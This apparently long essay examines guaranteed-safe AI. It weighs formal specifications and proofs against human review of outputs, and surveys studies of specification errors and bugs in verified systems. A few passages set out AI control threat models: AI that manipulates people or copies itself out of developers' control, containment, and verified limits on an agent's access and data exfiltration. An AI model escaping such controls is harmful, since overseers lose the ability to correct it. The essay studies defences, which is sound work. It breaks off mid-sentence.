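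In his comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds approves of runtime monitoring but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. The formula also shows why monitoring would still help, since the proof limits ε while the monitor reduces *q*. If the backup controller prevents nine in ten of the blackouts that a wrong model would cause, the total falls from 0.0011 to 0.0002. He does have a point about the word "guarantee", which covers only ε.

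Moving the burden still helps. An engineer who reviews the AI's daily plans also needs a view of how high demand may go and what may break. If that view is wrong, the engineer will approve bad plans, just as the verifier would. But the engineer can also have the right view and misapply it, which is easy to do with 24 hourly rules and a huge number of possible demand patterns. The proof removes that second source of error. One commenter under Ammann's essay, who works on guaranteed-safe AI but agrees with most of Hatfield-Dodds's talk, similarly says that guarantees for each component confine the error to the gaps between the world and the model and between the world and the specification.

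When people stop looking at outputs, they can also miss problems that the model leaves out. An engineer who sees ice on the turbine blades may reject a plan that depends on wind, even if nobody listed ice as a fault. A verifier would approve the plan unless the model allowed for ice. The formula includes this omission in δ, but daily reviews give somebody at least a chance to notice it.

Threat modelling, which Hatfield-Dodds prefers, starts much like writing a specification and a world model, because both require people to list the dangers and say how each could come about. The formal version takes more work because people must then turn the list into mathematics. The extra work makes most sense when the steps from the list to a safe decision are too long or too frequent for people to check, as they are with the batteries.

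## The case that the gain is confined to well-understood domains

The island's batteries suit guaranteed-safe AI unusually well. Engineers understand the physics of a small grid and have years of meter readings, and blackouts are easy to notice. Some proponents and critics agree that written specifications can improve on output evaluation in a setting like this, but doubt that specifications can do so everywhere.

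Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the approach works best in domains that scientists understand well and where chaotic dynamics don't dominate. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly, so a sound model soon has to allow almost any outcome. She thinks the approach works less well for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless the law of large numbers smooths out their differences. She doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

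The law of large numbers makes a town easier to model than one of its residents. Suppose each household has a one in ten chance of running a 2-kilowatt kettle at a given moment, independently of the others. A single household draws 0.2 kilowatts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6, three times the average. For 2,500 households, the average is 500 kilowatts and the standard deviation is only 30, or 6% of the average. But if everyone is watching the same football match, the households are no longer independent, and at half-time the kettles could draw close to 5,000 kilowatts.

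In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but he objects when people offer this as a replacement for generally capable AI or for work on its safety. He doesn't think explicitly written software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. He thinks people should use such software wherever it does perform better, but somebody still has to deal with the risks of the remaining tasks.

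### What makes a specification easier to judge

Galois, a company that verifies software for clients, has tried to specify many kinds of system. Its *Specifications Don't Exist* says that the most useful formal specifications tend to be mathematically clean and easy to reason about, and to describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users tend to agree on them, and they tend to change little as the system evolves. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems) naturally have specifications like this, and they are also formal verification's success stories. Galois calls such systems "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche".

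Once the world model is included, four conditions seem to matter most.

**A settled vocabulary**

Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format. PDF has a well-maintained standard, but users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Galois couldn't classify most of the documents in a large collection as good or bad. Its final specification neither matched what real readers do nor settled what they should do.

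In some domains, failure can be stated briefly. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives the example of steam locomotives, which very rarely leave the rails, so engineers can argue that a locomotive is safe without considering streets, fields and beaches. A short statement can also apply to a complicated system. The compiler for the Rust programming language guarantees that a program written in the language's safe part won't cause memory errors, whatever else the program does.

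Electrical engineers already have equations for current and voltage that they have tested on many grids. In a domain without such a validated model, people have to judge a new model as well as a new specification.

Ideally, an error in the model shows up before it does much harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses thalidomide as an example of late feedback, since chemists could make the drug before biologists could check its long-term side effects. A runtime monitor can't help much if the evidence arrives years later.

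Even a good specification may not be worth writing if the outputs are easy to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people can safely use AI to fold proteins or find mathematical proofs, because they can verify the answer without knowing how the AI produced it. They can do this even when a full specification of the task would be impractical to write.

### Six domains

Nobody has measured how well different domains meet these conditions, so the following comparison is rough.

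| Domain | Settled vocabulary | Short statement of failure | Validated model | Fast feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network firewall | Yes: standards define addresses and connections | Yes: traffic passes outside an approved connection | Mostly: software and hardware are well understood | Yes in testing, though a real breach may stay hidden |
| Island grid | Mostly: people must agree on what counts as a blackout | Yes: a blackout, with a permitted risk | Yes for circuits; demand needs a range | Yes: within seconds |
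| Supply-chain planning | Partly: contracts define a late delivery, but not whose order matters most | Often: a hospital runs out of a listed medicine | Partly: good for stock, weaker for buyers and suppliers | Days to months |
| Drug design | Partly: clear for molecules, less so for "safe" | Only for narrow properties, such as binding to a listed receptor | Only for parts of the body | Often years |
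| Advice to a person | No | No: the same advice can help or harm | No | Often slow, and hard to interpret |
| Open-ended research by an AI | No: research changes the concepts | Only for limits on access and resources | No: research explores what the model leaves out | Fast for some experiments, slow for consequences |

The firewall meets the conditions best. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading candidate for a demonstration, partly because feedback is much faster in information technology. Power grids and water systems now use the internet to send data that once travelled along dedicated wires, so a secure connection between two points would be valuable. The firewall would still let in an attacker who had stolen an operator's password, unless the specification covered stolen passwords.

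Ammann considers supply chains, like electricity grids, a good fit for guaranteed-safe AI. Warehouse stock follows simple arithmetic, but people who hear of a shortage tend to buy at the same time. A verifier could prove that a plan copes with any demand up to three times the normal level, but planners would have to decide whether that is enough.

In drug design, a specification may be more useful for the process than for the drug. Ammann's 2026 programme plan lists clinical trials as a possible application. A verifier might prove that a trial never gives a new dose to more than ten patients before doctors review the results. Doctors would still have to run the trial to find out whether the drug harms them. For scientific models with uncertain causes, such as those of epidemics or the climate, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This is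 a much weaker guarantee, since a consistent model can still be wrong.

The harm from advice is harder to model than a demand band based on meter readings because it depends on who receives the advice. Telling someone to stop taking a medicine may be right for one patient and fatal for another. Worden argues that a world model meant to veto harmful outputs must represent people's social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. He also thinks the AI needs an explicit model of the understanding it shares with the user.

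Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that in open-ended research, a specification is likely to fall well short of what people intend. People can specify how much computing power a research AI may use or which laboratory equipment it may operate, but they can't list in advance every discovery that would be dangerous to publish.

### How much valuable work qualifies

In response to the objection that the approach is too narrow, Ammann says suitable domains are more common than one might expect, and her 2026 plan lists 39 examples. Fifteen concern software or computer hardware, and the rest range from medical devices to construction schedules. She also argues that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the damage that malicious people or AI systems could do, even if the approach never spread much further.

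Proving applications safe one at a time has a limit, because harm can arise from how they interact. A battery controller and a water-pump controller might each have a valid proof that relies on the same diesel generator as a backup. If both need it at once, one of them may fail. To catch this, someone would have to model the two systems together.

Critics doubt that the list can grow far enough. Galois expects that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. Its clients may offer a two-slide presentation as their specification, or 7,000 pages of requirements. When Galois asks clients whether some behaviour should be allowed, they often haven't thought about it.

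These difficulties mostly concern complete specifications, which guaranteed-safe AI doesn't need. The Rust example shows that a useful guarantee can cover one kind of failure in a program that nobody has fully specified. PDF is more worrying, because Galois also found no clear definition of an insecure document, so even a specification limited to harm would have been hard to write. But the boundary can move. Galois points out that the systems we can specify today became specifiable only through half a century of work on the tools.

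AI may extend that work, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safety for AI agents based on language models. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task.

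Guarantees must also leave the AI able to do its job. In one study that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a safety check blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that used software tools to carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. A specification for the whole plan might have worked better than a check on single actions. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings, including several of these, as very low, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

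Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much economically valuable work the approach could cover. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It used an AI model to score how feasible it would be to train AI on each of 17,951 work tasks from a US database by reinforcement learning. In this method, a system improves by trial and error in pursuit of a reward. Its feasibility depends partly on whether someone can check the result and simulate the setting, and both also matter for guaranteed-safe AI.

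About 44% of the tasks needed a human body and scored zero. The AI model rated the others on how objectively someone could check the result, from 1 (rare experts disagree) to 10 (a program can decide). The average was 5.2, and at least a quarter of these tasks scored 7 or more. Power dispatchers, reactor operators and air traffic controllers ranked above the median on the overall index. Among tasks that didn't need a body, those of physicists, editors and writers ranked below it. This broadly matches the table of domains, with control work near the top and research near the bottom.

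The index doesn't estimate what people can formally specify, and it could overstate or understate it. A developer can train an AI in a simulator that has no proven bound on its error, so a high score doesn't mean a sound world model exists. A low score could also mislead, because people may be able to define harm even when they can't define good work. The index also leaves out physical tasks that a robot could do, and a count of tasks is a poor measure of their economic value. Two other AI models produced very similar rankings of occupations, but they may share the same biases.

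### AI more capable than people

Ammann intends the approach for AI systems more capable than those that can significantly help malicious people cause large-scale harm, but less capable than those that could discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Systems in this range might manipulate people, copy themselves out of their developers' control, or do research and development on their own, including on themselves. She thinks current safety methods are probably inadequate for them.

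The upper limit makes sense because a world model can contain only the physics that people or their tools have put into it. An AI that had discovered a new physical effect could propose a plan that is safe according to the model but causes harm through that effect. The runtime monitor might detect the problem only after the harm had begun.

The range includes AI that can exploit human psychology, although Ammann doesn't think the approach can make chatbots safe. Both positions can hold if people don't talk freely to such an AI. She describes a form of containment in which people still get useful information from it. On the island, the AI could submit battery plans with proofs but couldn't chat with the engineers about them.

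Verification can also protect the systems around an AI whose answers nobody can certify. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests proving properties such as that an agent operates only within approved systems, reads and writes only the resources it has permission to use, and can't send out more data than a set limit. The agenda accepts that verification can't eliminate all risks, but argues that securing even the formally definable parts leaves an AI much less to exploit. These properties come close to meeting all four conditions, and they don't need rewriting when the agent becomes more capable.

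Hatfield-Dodds argues that restricting AI to being a tool wouldn't last. Someone could ask the tool for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and run that request in a loop, which would make the tool act as an agent. In a comment under Ammann's essay, Omohundro worries that even small models running on phones may become powerful enough to cause harm, so he wants infrastructure that no AI can subvert. The loop is less dangerous if the robot accepts only commands that come with a valid safety proof, but Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to machines without that check.

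People can also carry out an AI's advice themselves. Suppose an AI recommends that the islanders scrap their diesel generator and buy an undersea cable. A verified firewall can stop the AI from switching the generator off, but it can't show whether the recommendation is good or stop the islanders from removing the generator if the AI persuades them. The islanders still have to evaluate the advice as an output, or decide not to ask for it.

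The islanders might be able to make part of the question formal. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* suggests that fully general AI may be impossible to verify formally, but that people can probably use it to develop specifications and then solutions that they can certify. The islanders could ask which of three cable designs keeps the risk of a blackout below 1 in 10,000 per day at the lowest cost. A verifier could check the answer against a model of the cables. If the AI also drafted the question and the model, the islanders would need to notice if it had left out damage from ships' anchors.

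## Whether people can tell that a formal specification is wrong

No tool could tell the islanders for certain whether a draft like this had left something out. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because it has to match what the user wants. Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks an AI to remove the duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. Both readings have a precise specification, and no proof can show which one the user meant.

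### Testing a specification

Lahiri proposes testing specifications, much as programmers test code, to check that they are *sound*, meaning they accept correct behaviour, and *complete*, meaning they reject incorrect behaviour. These terms mean something different when applied to a world model. Incompleteness is the dangerous fault in a safety specification because it lets harmful plans through, while unsoundness only rejects plans that people would have accepted.

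An earlier paper, Lahiri's *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), turns both properties into measurements. Someone supplies a set of tests, each an input *i* with its correct output *o*. The specification is sound on those tests if it accepts every pair (*i*, *o*). A program then alters the outputs, for instance by dropping an element from a list, and completeness is

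(altered pairs that the specification rejects) / (all altered pairs).

A specification that accepts everything is perfectly sound and scores 0 for completeness.

Lahiri's main example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists, *a* and *b*. It has two conditions:

1. For every *x*, *x* ∈ result ⇒ (*x* ∈ *a* and *x* ∈ *b*).
2. No element appears in the result twice.

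Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", their highest grade, but it scored 0.6 for completeness. For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the correct result is 4 and 5. A result of 6 correctly fails condition 1. But 4 alone passes, and so does an empty list, because it has no element that could break either condition. Replacing ⇒ with ⇔ in condition 1 fixes this by requiring the result to include every element the lists share.

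Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in this collection. Its scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, but at least two more specifications labeled "strong" were too weak. One was for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the answer be at least as large as every difference. For the list 2, 5, 9, the right answer is 7, but 1,000 would also pass.

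In three other cases, a "strong" specification rejected the expected output. The 2026 article counts two of these and calls them inconsistent specifications. But according to the 2024 paper, the tests were wrong because the reviewers had miscopied them from another collection. One gave the cube of 5 as 25. The reviewers also missed these mistakes, so the measurements depend on people supplying correct tests.

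For a safety specification, the altered outputs would have to be harmful, since the island's specification doesn't need to reject every battery plan except the best. The engineers could add harms, such as a village without power for twenty minutes, to the records of ordinary days and see whether the specification rejects the altered days, but they would have to think of the harms themselves.

### What reviewers miss

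The common-elements task also appears in an experiment on how well people spot errors. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written postcondition (a condition that the function's output must meet). Participants could read the function's code and description, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both correct and incorrect postconditions, and more experienced programmers did no better.

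For the common-elements function, 92% recognised the correct postcondition and 10% spotted the incorrect one. The incorrect one compares the result with a filtered copy of the first list without removing repeats from that copy. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct result is [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. The error matters only when the first list repeats a number that is also in the second.

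All the incorrect postconditions in this study were unsound in Lahiri's sense, which is the less dangerous fault for safety. Participants also rated how fully each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. Kaufman and Murali conclude that programmers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. But for correct postconditions, the ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with a measure of how many bugs each one could catch, which seems too weak to rely on.

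Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested a case closer to guaranteed-safe AI. They used signal temporal logic, a language for requirements about how quantities change over time, to specify robots' movements in a game of capture the flag. For each of 30 specifications, 62 participants judged whether every plan that met it would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

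Participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. They usually recognised valid specifications but were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well tended to score higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right.

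Training does help with simpler questions. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), students and researchers who had learned a related logic judged whether a given sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found a higher success rate than in their own experiment, though people again had more trouble when the right answer was no.

These results are a poor guide to what the island's engineers could do. Kaufman and Murali's participants spent about two minutes on each question, and most participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment had no background in formal methods. Engineers who have run a grid for years could spend weeks on one specification. But that specification would be much longer, and the tendency to approve appeared in both experiments.

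### Asking about examples

People may judge concrete cases better than formulas. A tool called TiCoder relies on this when it helps programmers choose between AI-written programs. The programmer describes a function in ordinary language, and an AI writes several candidate programs and a set of tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and looks for tests on which the candidates disagree. If *p* candidates pass a test and *f* fail it, the test scores

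min(*p*, *f*) / max(*p*, *f*),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if they all agree. The programmer sees the highest-scoring test and says whether its output is right. TiCoder then removes the candidates that contradict the answer.

Lahiri reports that 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, up from 40% without it. The original study, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues' *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), lists only six of the 15 as working in industry and the other nine as academics. Each participant did three short tasks, one without TiCoder and two with different versions of it. In each task, they had to pick the correct program from five candidates, four of them faulty, or say that none was correct. TiCoder users first answered questions about two tests, and correct answers narrowed the list to three or four candidates.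 Part of the improvement may come from this shorter list.

The 84% is for the version in which participants approved or rejected an output the AI suggested. When they had to supply the output themselves, the figure was 64%, which in such a small study was not significantly better than 40%. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer approved it. When TiCoder left the answer blank, half of the participants wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a 3 if the AI had suggested it. A mistake like this is serious because TiCoder then removes every correct program.

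When simulated users answer TiCoder's questions without mistakes, most of the benefit comes from the first question. On one collection of programming problems, GPT-4's first suggestion was right 67% of the time without TiCoder, 82% after one answer and 84% after five.

The approved tests are a small part of a formal specification. People in the study produced them without having to read one, by judging outputs in a few cases that a tool had picked as informative.

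### Other aids to checking

The same idea works for choosing between specifications. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user who cannot write temporal logic looks at sample behaviours of, say, a delivery robot and labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. Each label eliminates the candidate formulas that are inconsistent with it. If every label halved the number of candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million to one. The labels can reveal that the robot should visit the kitchen *before* the office and not just at some point. Labelling cannot find the formula the user wants if it is not among the candidates.

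A *counterexample generator* checks a single draft specification against something an engineer thinks it should guarantee, for instance that the hospital never loses power for more than a minute. The program searches for a sequence of events that meets the draft but breaks this expectation. If it finds one, either the draft is too weak or the engineer expected too much. The method catches missing and badly worded conditions, as long as somebody thinks to ask about them.

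Other tools look for *surprising consequences* and need no such question. They can check whether a requirement is impossible to meet, or impossible to violate. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an example of the latter. The requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed should go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. A user with a background in logic wrote

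◇₍₀,₃₀₎ ((*v* > 100) ⇒ □₍₀,₂₀₎ (*v* > 100)).

Here ◇ means "at some moment in the interval" and □ means "throughout the interval", counted from that moment. The formula therefore requires a moment in the first 30 seconds at which, if the speed is above 100, it stays above 100 for the next 20 seconds. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in those 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the "if" isn't met and the formula is true. If the speed is above 100 for all 30 seconds, the formula is true from the start. The user needed "and" instead of "if". A tool can detect this error because no possible journey violates the formula, but it wouldn't detect that the user had written 10 instead of 100.

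Engineers can also alter a specification on purpose, for example by deleting a condition or changing 20 minutes to 200, and then rerun all the tests and proofs. If the results stay the same, the condition may be redundant, or the tests may never exercise it. Planted errors can also show how well reviewers find mistakes. If reviewers find 5 of 10 planted errors, along with 3 real ones, we can estimate that there were about 6 real errors, so about 3 remain. The estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, which is doubtful for the subtle ones that matter most.

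Finally, an AI can *translate the formula back* into plain language, so people can compare it with what they asked for. This should expose an obvious misreading, such as the wrong meaning of "remove the duplicates". The evidence on subtler errors is discouraging. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, explanations in English gave no overall benefit, even when they matched the postcondition exactly. People given explanations that left out part of the postcondition were less accurate than people given exact ones, and more confident than people given none.

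None of these methods can find a requirement that nobody thought of. Suppose a battery plan keeps the power on but lets the voltage sag every evening, which slowly ruins the clinic's vaccine refrigerators. If the world model leaves out voltage, so will every generated example, altered condition and faithful translation. If the model includes voltage, an example might show the sag, and someone from the clinic might see the problem. So examples can remind people of requirements they forgot to state, but only if an example includes the relevant quantity and reaches someone who knows why it matters.

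### Specifications written by AI

AI increasingly writes the specifications that people have to check, but it hasn't always helped people write their own. In Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues' *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (2025), undergraduates' specifications were no more correct with ChatGPT than without it, and students who trusted it less tended to do better. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students succeeded at 85.7% of their tasks with an AI tool. But they had tests that would pass only with a correct specification, so they didn't have to judge for themselves when they had finished.

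Benchmarks for AI in this field measure different things. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) mainly tests whether an AI can write code and a proof for a given specification. The models it tested solved, between them, 96.8% of a set of 782 verification tasks in the language Dafny, but this figure does not measure whether the specifications were right. *VERINA* (2025) has separate tasks for code, specification and proof, with reference answers that people have checked. CLEVER, a similar benchmark with 161 problems, also includes specifications written by experts.

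AI systems have recently become much better at writing formal specifications. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to write specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Within four attempts, the larger model produced an acceptable specification for 21.9% of VERINA's problems before training and 90.5% after. On the researchers' own test set of 300 programming problems, its score rose from 14.3% to 84.3%. A specification counts as acceptable on that test set if it passes a set of test cases and satisfies AI judges.

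Those checks missed some errors. An automated process had written the reference specifications and programs for the 300 problems, and all of them had passed the test cases and the AI judges. When experts compared them with the problem descriptions, they found errors in 21 of the 300, or 7%. In nine cases the process had written two versions of a specification with the same misunderstanding, so Wang and colleagues' proof that the two versions agreed was correct but did not expose the error. Attempts to prove the programs correct revealed one error that the experts had missed.

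This is the best evidence here that people can find specification faults that automatic checks missed. The reviewers were specialists checking a benchmark they were about to publish, and they had short problem descriptions to compare the specifications with. Nobody knows how many errors they overlooked. Ratings are weaker evidence because they show only that a specification looked good to the rater. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students trained in formal specification rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones, but people in Kaufman and Murali's experiment also approved about half of the incorrect postconditions.

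### The missing comparison

None of these experiments shows whether people judge specifications better than outputs. Kaufman and Murali had no group that looked for errors in the code, and Fakhoury and colleagues had no group that read formal specifications. We can't compare their results either, because Kaufman and Murali's 49% is the share of incorrect postconditions that people caught, while Fakhoury and colleagues' 40% is how often people chose correctly among five programs.

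An experiment could settle much of this by using the same tasks for both kinds of judgment. Researchers would write correct specifications for, say, 20 small control problems like the island's batteries, and plant an error in half of them. For each faulty specification, an AI would produce plans that meet it, some harmful and some harmless. One group of reviewers would check the specifications, a second would check the plans, and a third would check the specifications with the help of generated examples. All three groups would get the same description of what the owners want and the same amount of time. The error-free half is needed to measure false alarms, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error.

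Checking specifications and checking plans should be compared by how many harmful plans would still go ahead. Suppose reviewers catch 50% of the faulty specifications and 80% of the harmful plans they read. If they have time to read every plan, checking plans prevents more harm. If they can read only half of the plans, checking plans stops 40% of the harmful ones, while checking specifications stops 50% on average.

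Planting errors in specifications would test only whether reviewers catch errors the researchers had thought of. To test whether they catch others, researchers could give them old specifications whose gaps were discovered only after people had relied on them, along with only what was known at the time.

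## What has gone wrong in systems and theorems that were proved

Some specifications have had gaps that people discovered only later. Programmers have proved many pieces of software correct, and others have then searched that software for bugs. Mathematicians have written thousands of theorems in a form that a computer can check, and have recorded the statements that turned out to be wrong.

### Three verified distributed systems

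A distributed system keeps copies of data on several computers so that it can keep working if one crashes or a message gets lost. The protocols that keep the copies in agreement are hard to program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems whose developers had machine-checked proofs of correctness. They spent more than eight months reading code and specifications. They also ran the systems with a tool that repeated and reordered network messages, interrupted disk writes and made operating system calls fail. They found 16 bugs.

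| System | Protocol | Unverified surroundings | Specification | Verification tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IronFleet | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The surroundings here are the *shim layer*, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Developers have to model what this code does, and the proof holds only if their model is right, so the model is a small world model. Chapar's algorithms need a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data, and a single lost message could permanently hide an update from a server's users.

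Verdi's developers assumed that a server writes each entry in its log completely or not at all. If a server crashed halfway through writing an entry, it crashed again every time it tried to recover. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the three systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, and they found no shim-layer bugs in it.

One Verdi bug is harder to classify. A server ran out of stack memory, which a program uses to track unfinished function calls, when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug, but the function that crashed came from verified code, and the proof didn't cover memory use.

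IronFleet's specification had a different kind of gap. It didn't require servers to carry out a request only once if it arrived twice, although the servers did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this safeguard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that the property they set out to prove didn't include this requirement. The original code behaved correctly and the proof was valid, but two groups of experts disagreed about what the specification should have said.

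The bugs in the verification tools were less subtle. IronFleet's build tool ran a verifier on each file and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, the build tool stopped reading before the error message and reported success, even for a program that asserted something false. IronFleet also came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. Neither fault was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. The island could have the same problem even with a perfect proof checker of a few hundred lines. If the script that runs the checker treats a crash as a pass, it will approve any battery plan when the checker crashes.

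For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs from a year of reports for four widely used unverified systems. Twelve were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They decline to compare totals, because the unverified systems are much larger, have far more users and were searched for bugs in a different way. Jones (2017), in a mailing-list post titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that the useful comparison is with software checked by other techniques using the same resources. The study's data don't allow that comparison. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after months of looking is good evidence that the proofs prevented such bugs, at least in three research prototypes.

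### One test for verified and unverified compilers

Research on compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, offers a more direct comparison. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, usually one in the minority. This method works only if each program has a single correct output, which is hard to ensure because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets the compiler choose in another 52.

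In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning. CompCert's developers had proved much of it correct, and its wrong translations came from parts that the proof didn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues put the number of CompCert bugs at 11.

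The proved part of CompCert did much better. A compiler's middle end rewrites a program to make it run faster. Yang and colleagues found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. They found none in CompCert after about six CPU-years of testing (a CPU-year is one processor running for a year), according to a passage quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). This is the cleanest comparison of verified and unverified compilers, because both were tested with the same tool, Csmith. But Csmith didn't yet generate programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion. CompCert also attempts fewer optimisations than the large mainstream compilers, so it has fewer chances to get one wrong.

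A formal specification helps less if nobody proves that the code meets it. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a public formal specification. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a blog post by the software-testing company Antithesis, describes how faults arise when programmers turn that specification into production code. Antithesis still thinks that starting without one would lead to many more bugs.

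### A kernel and a helicopter

The best-known verified operating-system kernel is seL4. A kernel controls which programs may use the computer's memory and devices, and seL4's developers proved that its C code does what its specification says. The proof relied on a list of assumptions:

- The compiler and the hardware work correctly.
- The start-up code and some short passages in assembly language, which the proof didn't cover, are correct.
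- The kernel manages the processor's caches properly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are either trustworthy or under control.

The seL4 proof also doesn't rule out timing channels, through which one program learns another's secrets by measuring how long operations take. Yang and colleagues note that a faulty C compiler could undermine seL4. Its developers had written down the assumption that the compiler was correct, so they knew to work on it next. For some processors, they later extended the proof to the compiled machine code, so it no longer depends on the compiler.

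DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested seL4 against attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Early in the programme, professional attackers could take over the helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4 and kept less trusted programs in separate compartments.

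In a later test, the attackers started with full control of one compartment, which ran Linux. They could crash that compartment but couldn't break out of it or disturb the flight. The separation between compartments, which seL4's proofs cover, held even though the attackers began with more access than most outsiders could get.

A failed attack doesn't show that no attack exists. The engineers had changed the whole design along with the kernel, so comparing the helicopter before and after doesn't show how much of the improvement came from proof. Separation protects against only some dangers. The helicopter can still fly to the wrong place if correct software relies on a false satellite-navigation signal.

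### A larger share of fewer errors

All the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were outside the verified protocols. Proof raises the share of errors in specifications and boundaries by removing errors elsewhere, so a higher share doesn't show that proof makes them more dangerous. Suppose an unverified battery controller has 100 bugs, 60 in its control logic and 40 at its interfaces with the meters, the network and the disk. If a proof removes 58 of the 60, 42 bugs remain. The boundary's share has risen from 40% to 95%, although it still has 40 bugs.

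Verification can also add errors. Five of the 16 bugs in Fonseca and colleagues' study were in specifications or verification tools, which an unverified system may not have. If the battery controller gained five such errors, it would have 47 in total, still fewer than half the original number. None of the five in the study had made a server misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component fails only if its code contains a mistake that a gap in the specification or verifier hides, and IronFleet had such a gap but no matching mistake in its code.

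If developers with a proof tested the rest of their system less, the number of boundary errors would rise, but neither study measures whether this happens. Both recommend testing verified systems, and Fonseca and colleagues note that the interfaces where they found the bugs typically have only a few hundred lines of code. Their toolkit for testing these interfaces detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it around those bugs, so it may do worse on new ones.

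### Proving the wrong theorem

Mathematics has no networks or disks to go wrong, but a proof can still be about the wrong statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes:

for every even *n* > 2, there are primes *p* and *q* with *n* = *p* + *q*.

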